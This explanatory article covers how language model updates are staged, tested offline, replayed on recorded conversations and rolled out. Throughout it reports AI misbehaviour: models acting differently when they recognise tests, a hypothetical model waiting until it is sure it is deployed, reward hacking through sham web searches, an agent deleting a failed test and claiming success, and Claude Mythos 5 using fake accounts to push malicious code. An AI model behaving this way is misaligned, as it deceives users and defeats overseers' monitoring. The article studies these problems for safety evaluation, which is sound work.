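# Staged rollouts, canary releases and trusted-tester phases for language model updates

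## What changes in a model update and the stages by which it reaches users

In a staged rollout, developers release a software update to a few people first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Developers of large language models, the systems that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seldom give an update to all their users at once. They may test it on recorded conversations, then with their own staff, invited outsiders and a small share of the public. At each step they decide whether to widen access, wait or withdraw the update. The method comes from ordinary web services, where a bad update usually produces error messages or slow pages, but a language model can get worse without producing either.

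### What an update can change

A name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" covers several layers of software, and a developer can change any of them without changing the name.

The deepest layer is the weights, the billions of numbers from which the model computes each next piece of text. Changing them takes more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. They train it on examples of ideal answers and then run reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. All training after the base model is called post-training. The reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer,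 among other things, and the balance between them shapes how the finished model behaves.

In the year after May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o without changing the model's name. Such updates often combine many small changes that engineers have tested separately. The combination can make the model behave badly even when each change looked good on its own, and OpenAI suspects this is why GPT-4o began flattering users after the April 2025 update.

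The system prompt is much quicker to change. It consists of plain-language instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added in April 2026 to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The line limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later ran broader evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two Claude models, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it. Instructions can also change by accident. In July 2025 a code update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, restored discarded instructions, and the altered version ran for 16 hours before its developer disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the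 chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Claude Code is an example of a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, settings and system prompt. In March 2026 Anthropic changed how this harness handled sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money when the user came back. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) did not have these problems.

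How much the harness matters in general is less clear. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks that cross languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, OpenAI's rival harness, while GLM-5.1's scores barely changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming test, reports a small effect overall, with the choice of harness explaining only 0.3% of the variation in success across 642 tasks. That figure needs some care, since the choice of model explained only 2.7%, and one of the three models lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one of the harnesses. The use of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) varied more than success did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A developer who changes a harness therefore has to test it with the specific model that will run in it, and measure token use as well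 as success.

Default settings matter because most people never change them. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and after about a month the company reversed the change.

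The last part that can change is the serving software, which routes requests and runs the model on its chips. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in this software that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. The second was a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and the third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chip. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Customers can request either a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of the model, or an alias, which is a stable name that the developer can point at a new snapshot.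 Requesting a snapshot avoids a change of weights but does not protect against faults like these.

### The stages of release

Every update should begin with offline evaluation, in which the developer tests the model on prepared prompts before real users depend on its answers. Later stages bring the update closer to real use, and the developer can skip some of them or change their order.

A developer can test a new model on recorded conversations between users and an older model by removing the older model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, after removing identifying details. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded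 business customers and API traffic. Users never see the new replies. The developer searches them for new kinds of faults and counts the known kinds to predict how often each will occur after release.

Employees use the update in their daily work, a stage software companies call dogfooding. This can reveal faults that prepared prompts do not. For example, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal access to a model after it took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had missed.

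Trusted testers are people or organisations outside the company whom the developer chooses, whereas in an opt-in alpha users volunteer to try something unfinished. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan in September 2026 to open the most advanced cybersecurity uses of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group before expanding access. OpenAI called the group "alpha testers", though it had picked them itself. The model as a whole went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers and API developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

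In a codename test, the developer places an unreleased model under a false name on a public leaderboard site, where visitors compare answers without knowing which company's model produced them. In an experimental channel, the developer openly offers the new version to anyone under a label such as "preview" or "beta", and keeps the right to change or withdraw it.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares the results. In a percentage rollout, a growing share of users or requests goes to the new version, for example 1%, then 10%, then all. The small first step is called a canary release. The developer may hold the rollout at one step for a soak period, a fixed time that allows faults that are slow to develop to appear. Full release occurs when the share reaches 100%.

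| Stage | Who is exposed | Who knows | What the developer measures | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | No live user | The developer | Rates of known faults; new kinds of fault | Nothing to reverse |
| Staff use | Employees, and any systems the model can reach | Employees | Expert impressions, incidents | Easily, apart from actions already taken |
| Trusted testers | Chosen people and organisations | The testers | Detailed reports on abilities and misuse | Easily, apart from what testers have learned or built |
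| Opt-in alpha | Volunteers | The volunteers | Direct feedback | Easily; volunteers expect changes |
| Codename test | Visitors to a public site | Visitors know of a test, but not whose model it is | Votes between answers | Easily |
| Experimental channel | Anyone who picks the labelled version | Users who notice the label | Usage, complaints, faults | Less easily once people build on it |
| A/B test | A random share of users | Often only the developer | Ratings, preferences, usage | Easily: end the test |
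| Canary release | A small share of live traffic | Often only the developer | Errors, delays, measures that must not get worse | Easily: send traffic back to the old version |
| Full release | Everyone | Everyone, if the developer announces it | Complaints, continuing monitoring | With most difficulty |

A popular preview can reach far more people than an A/B test, so exposure does not grow evenly down the table. The column on whether users know they have a new version matters more for judging a release, because a volunteer in an alpha can treat a strange answer as a possible fault of the new version and report it. Someone in an A/B test or a canary usually has no reason to suspect anything has changed.

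### Canaries, A/B tests and the missing error signal

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running reliable services, defines canarying as putting a change into only part of a service for a limited time and using the results to decide whether to continue. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners used to carry underground because the birds succumb to poisonous gas sooner than people do.

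In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If the canary receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.20 × 0.05), instead of 20%. An overall rate that small could be mistaken for ordinary noise, so engineers have to record errors separately for the canary and the control. They also have to compare the two over the same hours, because comparing this week with last week would mix the effect of the update with every other difference between the weeks. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, an automatic rule can stop the rollout and return users to the old version (a rollback).

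Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process", since both compare two versions across two groups. In *Canary Release* (2014), Danilo Sato of the software consultancy Thoughtworks advises against combining the two. A canary is meant to catch faults, while an A/B test checks a hypothesis, such as that users prefer the new version. An A/B test can also need days to gather enough data, and engineers want a canary rollout finished in minutes or hours.

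Sato's distinction is harder to maintain with a language model, because a flattering or subtly wrong answer arrives at normal speed with a success code. Brendan Burns, who worked on Microsoft's Azure Copilot, notes more generally in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (2025) that a new model or prompt rarely gives a clean "working" or "broken" signal. It makes some answers better and others worse, so the developer has to judge it across many conversations.

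A version that fails on 20% of requests will produce about ten errors in its first fifty, where a healthy service might produce none. Smaller declines in answer quality take far more data to detect. Suppose an update to a programming assistant lowers the share of tasks it solves from 70% to 67%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, at the 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly 3,800 scored tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and live conversations are not already scored. A canary can still catch crashes within minutes, but to catch worse answers it needs as large a sample and as long a run as an A/B test.

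### OpenAI's published review steps

The fullest public account of a release process is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025 after withdrawing the flattering update. Simon Willison (2025), in a blog note with the same title, compared the document to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the bug was in the model's personality.

OpenAI listed four kinds of check. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the new model at length to see whether it felt right. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confidently stating made-up information), but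 used those results more to track progress than to block a release. For its most powerful models, it added tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also red teamed these models, which means that people inside and outside the company tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. A candidate that passed these checks went to a small A/B test, where OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

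That list lacks several of the stages in the table, including replay of recorded conversations and an opt-in alpha. OpenAI promised to add an alpha "in some cases". It also promised that behavioural problems, including problems with personality, could in future block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

A newer document, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), adds the replay of recorded conversations to the review. OpenAI had already used the results in some deployment decisions and expected to rely on them more as the system became easier to run. It kept its targeted evaluations and red teaming because replay cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

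The other difference is that the 2025 list covered what had to happen before an update reached users, while the Astra rules also covered use by OpenAI's own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use them. These evaluations test, among other things, whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. Use was then restricted for a period before the models became more widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI introduced these rules for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, and they may not apply to a routine adjustment of ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI treated staff use of Astra as a deployment that needed safeguards, including monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the model's work.

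## Deciding whether live exposure is needed: what it shows that offline tests do not

The first people to use a faulty update will get its faulty answers. A developer can justify that only if live use is likely to reveal something that offline evaluation would not. Some faults appear only in live use, but others reach users because nobody wrote the right test, and the developer could have found those without exposing users to them.

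### Why offline tests miss faults

Some behaviour is too rare to turn up reliably in a test set. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though they had run a search. Williams and colleagues found this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies they graded from GPT-5.4's live traffic. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 ordinary prompts has only a 30% chance of producing at least one case, and a developer who saw one might take it for a fluke. However, rarity is a reason to test on more data, which recorded conversations can supply in large amounts before any live user is involved.

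Test writers also cannot write prompts for uses they do not know about. After the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus. A model that agrees too readily does a lot more damage when someone asks whether to leave a marriage than when someone wants a recipe converted to metric. A developer can learn about changes in how people use its models only from real use, but traffic to the current model shows them just as well as traffic to the new one, unless the update adds a new ability.

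Sometimes a test differs from real use in a way its writers never noticed. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and it still passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value instead of retrieving it. The first customer to save data that didn't fit the pattern would have lost it. Random test values would have exposed the problem without involving any customers.

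Even real sessions can mislead if they come from people who don't represent the wider user base. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) used language models to grade about 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Severe cases of overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset but only 0.1% of sessions from Transluce's own staff. Differences in the mix of models may account for part of the gap. Still, a company that looked only at its own engineers' sessions could easily conclude that the problem barely existed.

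Other faults take time to develop. The Claude Code bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had sat idle for over an hour, so a test that sends its prompts one after another would miss it. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would also miss faults caused by information ChatGPT carries over from earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which this memory made flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

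A developer can imitate some of this by scripting a very long conversation or by loading a test account with months of invented history. This may not always be worth the effort, since Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Nobody can script how a person's reliance on a chatbot grows over several weeks, because that change happens in the person.

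A fixed set of prompts does not show how people adapt to a model. An attacker who meets a refusal will reword the request and try again. Suppose a harmful request gets through 1% of the time. A test that tries each request once will measure a 99% refusal rate, yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Red teamers also adapt, so they catch part of the problem, but attackers outnumber them and can share whatever works. Ordinary users change their habits too, and may stop checking an agent's work after a month of good results.

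Finally, changes that are harmless alone can do harm together, as OpenAI suspects happened in its April 2025 update. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A developer combining ten changes only has to test the combination it intends to ship, not all 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, which would be far too many. OpenAI did test the combination it shipped. The offline results looked good because no release test measured flattery. A small A/B test exposed the model to live users, but it did not make up for the missing test because those users liked the model, so its results looked good too.

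### Evaluation awareness

All of these problems would exist even if a model treated tests exactly like real requests. But evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves.

Most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked which came from tests, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts in every category and wrongly labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Many of the clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file named "solution.py". The model thought about being tested less often when it wasn't asked. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, its written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% for real conversations.

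This awareness can grow without anyone training for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a part of o3's training that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. Over that period, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability to recognize tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

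The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in December 2026 that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

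The 96% figure shows that the model often considered whether it was in a test, not that it concluded it was. Even a model that reaches that conclusion may behave as it would have otherwise. The figure also comes from one test of one model, so it doesn't indicate how often models consider this possibility in ordinary use.

A low rate of mentioning tests is also hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a version saved during development). The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just write the thought down less often. OpenAI had the same problem with o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and overseers fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the ability-focused training and release,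 and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work with an obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports that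 removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. If this holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

However, there is also good evidence that models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

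A model's awareness of being tested can distort a result in either direction, so a developer has to measure the effect for its own model and test. Developers do not always publish such measurements. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

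During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had no part in the test, to approve malicious code. Newer models have since behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test. Anyone deciding whether to release one of those models would want to know which explanation is right.

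In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A stated belief that nothing is real is therefore a weak excuse for bad behaviour in a test, and the researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence regardless.

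Good test results deserve more suspicion if the model probably recognised the test. The developer can rerun the test with the obvious clues removed, and then again with a line stating the test's purpose. Large differences between the runs mean the original score is a poor forecast of live behaviour. That strengthens the case for a small, closely watched live trial, provided the behaviour in question would do little harm if it occurred.

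### The argument over iterative deployment

Offline tests will always miss some faults, so every developer leaves some for users to reveal. Developers that follow a policy of iterative deployment release successive models to the public partly to learn from their use. OpenAI argued briefly for this in its review of the April 2025 update, saying that it cannot predict every problem, that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging ones such as changes in tone, and that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice.

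The aftermath of that update partly supports the argument. OpenAI had no release test for flattery beforehand and began adding one afterwards, so a failure that affected one set of users led to a check that may protect later ones. Frequent releases may also give people and institutions time to get used to each model before a more powerful one arrives. OpenAI does not apply the argument to the most severe risks it knows of, for which it says it has extensive testing in place before launch.

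The policy assumes that failures will be small, visible and reversible. The April update's failure was not very visible to the people in the A/B test, who liked the update. It was also not fully reversible, because the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them, and restoring the old version cannot undo what someone did on its advice. Staged rollouts do keep failures small when harm grows with the number of users, since a fault that reaches 1% of users does roughly a hundredth of the harm. They offer little protection against an agent that can do serious damage in a single run. Mythos 5 targeted a real developer during a test, when no member of the public was using it through AISI.

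Another complaint is that a company that learns from harm to users is testing on the public. People in an A/B test or a canary seldom know they are in one, and they suffer the harm while the lessons mostly benefit the company and its later users. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

The best reply is that waiting has drawbacks too, because an update may correct faults that users would otherwise live with for longer. Developers can also give people more notice and more choice, and OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates. But this defence covers only faults that the developer could not reasonably have found itself. OpenAI did not need a full public release to discover that something was wrong with its April model. Some of its own expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because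 the users who tried it had responded well.

Competition discourages long soak periods, because a developer that holds an update for three weeks while its rivals release theirs puts itself at a disadvantage. A soak period is also tempting to cut because usually nothing happens in it. The April update went from its first rollout to all users in about a day, too fast to reveal any effect that builds up over weeks. OpenAI does not attribute that pace to competition, and its belief that the change was minor may fully explain it.

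A company used to shipping quickly can also repair quickly, as defenders of quick releases argue, but only once somebody has noticed the fault, and speed does not reveal faults that take time to emerge any sooner. Outside testing offers some protection because the developer does not fully control it. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June 2026 under a framework for testing models in advance, and that the model went live on 9 July. The framework is voluntary, though, and government testers, like other testers, have to deal with evaluation awareness.

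### Faults that live exposure also misses

*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a model that would misbehave only when it was sure it was really deployed, and would otherwise act as though it were in a test, even with no sign of one. Such a model could behave perfectly through staff use, a canary and months of full release, until it met a situation that could not be a test and where misbehaviour would achieve something.

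Live traffic has shown little sign of this so far. OpenAI searched a sample of ChatGPT replies and confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.03% of them. None of these cases showed that the model recognised the deployment it was in. That is mildly reassuring, but the search could only find reasoning that the model had written down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

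A canary can miss a fault simply because it is very rare, as can a replay of recorded conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A trial of a million live conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it, but after full release it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations a day.

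Developers can also monitor some conversations much less closely than others. OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well only because it believes it is being watched could misbehave when it concludes that its actions are less likely to be logged, for example because of strict data-retention rules. Those may be the conversations the developer is least able to check. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats from their study, so their production figures cannot rule out worse behaviour in those chats.

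Users also cannot report problems they do not see. In one session from Zhang's study, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. A user who trusted that summary would have had no reason to complain and might well have given a thumbs-up. Zhang found the deception because she had the full record and a grader checking for that behaviour. Such checks may become less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

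To look for faults like these, a developer has to create the dangerous conditions deliberately, in a closed environment where the model cannot reach real systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes this kind of adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. However, the model may recognize a staged emergency as a test, which is the problem of evaluation awareness again. Brazilek and Ornament propose, for discussion, making real deployments resemble tests so that a model could never be sure which it was in. Even if this worked, it would restrain only a model that was waiting to misbehave until it was certain it was not being tested, and would not prevent very rare ordinary faults.

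## Testing on recorded conversations and on the developer's own staff

Before any customer has the update, a developer can find many of the faults that prepared prompts miss by having the new model answer recorded conversations or by giving the model to its own staff for their daily work. Replaying conversations puts nobody at risk, and OpenAI has published how far off its forecasts from this method were. Staff use shows what the model does when its actions have consequences, but those actions can do real damage.

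### Deployment simulation in five steps

Williams and colleagues divide deployment simulation into five steps. First, the developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. Second, the new model replies under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service. For example, if someone asked ChatGPT last week to compare two mortgages and later asked whether the cheaper one was a scam, the new model reads the conversation up to that second question, including the old model's earlier answers, and then answers it.

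Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. Fourth, the developer adds any that the audit finds to its list and counts how often each listed behaviour occurs, using graders (language models with written instructions for labelling replies). If 20 replies in 100,000 misstate what a tool returned, the forecast for that behaviour is 20 per 100,000. The developer has to freeze the graders' instructions at this point, because rewording them later would slightly change what the graders measure.

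The fifth step comes after release, when the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic. The developer checks whether the audit missed a new behaviour, whether each known behaviour rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. Most offline tests can't be checked this way, because a score such as 96% on a set of difficult prompts is not a forecast that real use could disprove.

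OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. More than half of the 1.3 million conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's traffic in March 2026. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

### How accurate the forecasts were

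Williams and colleagues tested whether replaying recorded conversations could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method was to give each model a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and compare the scores. For the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

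Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct answers out of only 13, spread over three launches, so the replay's advantage rests on a handful of cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. The models produced none of it on the hard prompts, so the scores tied at zero and showed no direction of change, which counted as a miss. Without extremist content, the replay got 9 out of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7. The ties were still real failures, because extremist content in live traffic rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and the hard prompts showed no sign of the increase.

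The replay did less well against a simpler method, assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the only release that the researchers forecast before seeing the outcomes, the replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours and had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three.

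Many behaviours hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those the old rate is a prediction that is hard to improve on. The replay came closer than the old rate on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer does not know beforehand which behaviours are about to change.

The scored forecasts also differ from the ones OpenAI had before launch. The researchers filed a first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved their software and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. After the corrections, the replay still beat rates estimated from the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer treat that result as confirmatory. The March forecasts had not clearly beaten those rates (p = 0.13).

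Across the three launches the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, OpenAI reports. That is close enough to be useful, but some forecasts were much further off. These are six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
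| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in the first row, where false statements about tools tripled and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. In each of the last three rows, the replay predicted a rate below GPT-5.2's known rate, but the actual rate was above it. A developer who trusted those forecasts would have expected an improvement and released a model that did worse on those measures.

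The miss on emotional dependence matters for updates like the flattering one of April 2025. The 20 behaviours include no general measure of flattery; the closest are encouraging dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs. Replay as OpenAI ran it in this study might have missed the April fault, unless the audit for new behaviours had caught it. Adding a grader for flattery would take little extra work, because it could score replies that the new model has already written.

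### Calculator hacking

OpenAI calls the sham web searches described earlier, in which the model was doing arithmetic, "calculator hacking". A user may trust a number more if the model seems to have looked it up. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes the sham searches to a bug in training.

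OpenAI released GPT-5.1 without a test for this behaviour. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release using conversations between users and GPT-5, and their audit found the behaviour. It appeared in the new replies that GPT-5.1 wrote, so the old conversations did not need to contain it.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers already knew that GPT-5.1 had a fault of this kind, and it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the forecasts, so it was about as easy to find as a new fault could be. It was also the only significant new fault they knew of in those releases, so they could not test the audit on a second case. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers estimate that it would have caught any new behaviour occurring more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, or 20 times in their sample. That estimate assumes that the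 audit always detects a behaviour with at least ten examples in the replies it examines.

The fault was hard to forecast even though the researchers already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the graders found 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This should have removed any error caused by the choice of old conversations, but the largest errors remained. They suspect the cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the live service's, and they have since changed it. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live service, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

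Before relying on a replay, any developer can run the same check by having its current model answer recent traffic and comparing the results with the behaviour rates it already knows. If the replayed and known rates of a behaviour differ widely, the developer should not trust the forecast of that behaviour for the new model either. OpenAI ran this check on GPT-5.5 and reported a median error of 1.5-fold in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with that model.

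OpenAI also compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, instead of using GPT-5.5's real traffic, so that any error affecting both simulations equally would cancel out. The comparison predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and no calculator hacking. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of comparisons. A developer who tests 20 behaviours that way should expect about two to appear to change by chance.

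The fifth step failed for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had changed its simulation software too much since making those forecasts to check them fairly. A developer that keeps improving its replay system needs to keep the old version running too, so that it can measure how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A replayed conversation looks real to the model because nearly all of it is real. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones. Replaying conversations therefore largely removes the problem of evaluation awareness for chat.

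Agents are harder to replay because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the harm that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

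To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. When a language model simply guessed the tools' output, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

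That result depends on the judge. OpenAI reports 42% in the GPT-5.6 card, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. An ending can also be convincing and still contain too much or too little misbehaviour. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones.

Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic found something similar with an automated auditor that invents test scenarios. When they gave it system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, its scenarios passed as real 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The tested model's cheating rate did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not understated cheating by much in that experiment.

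### Replay by outsiders, and what replay leaves out

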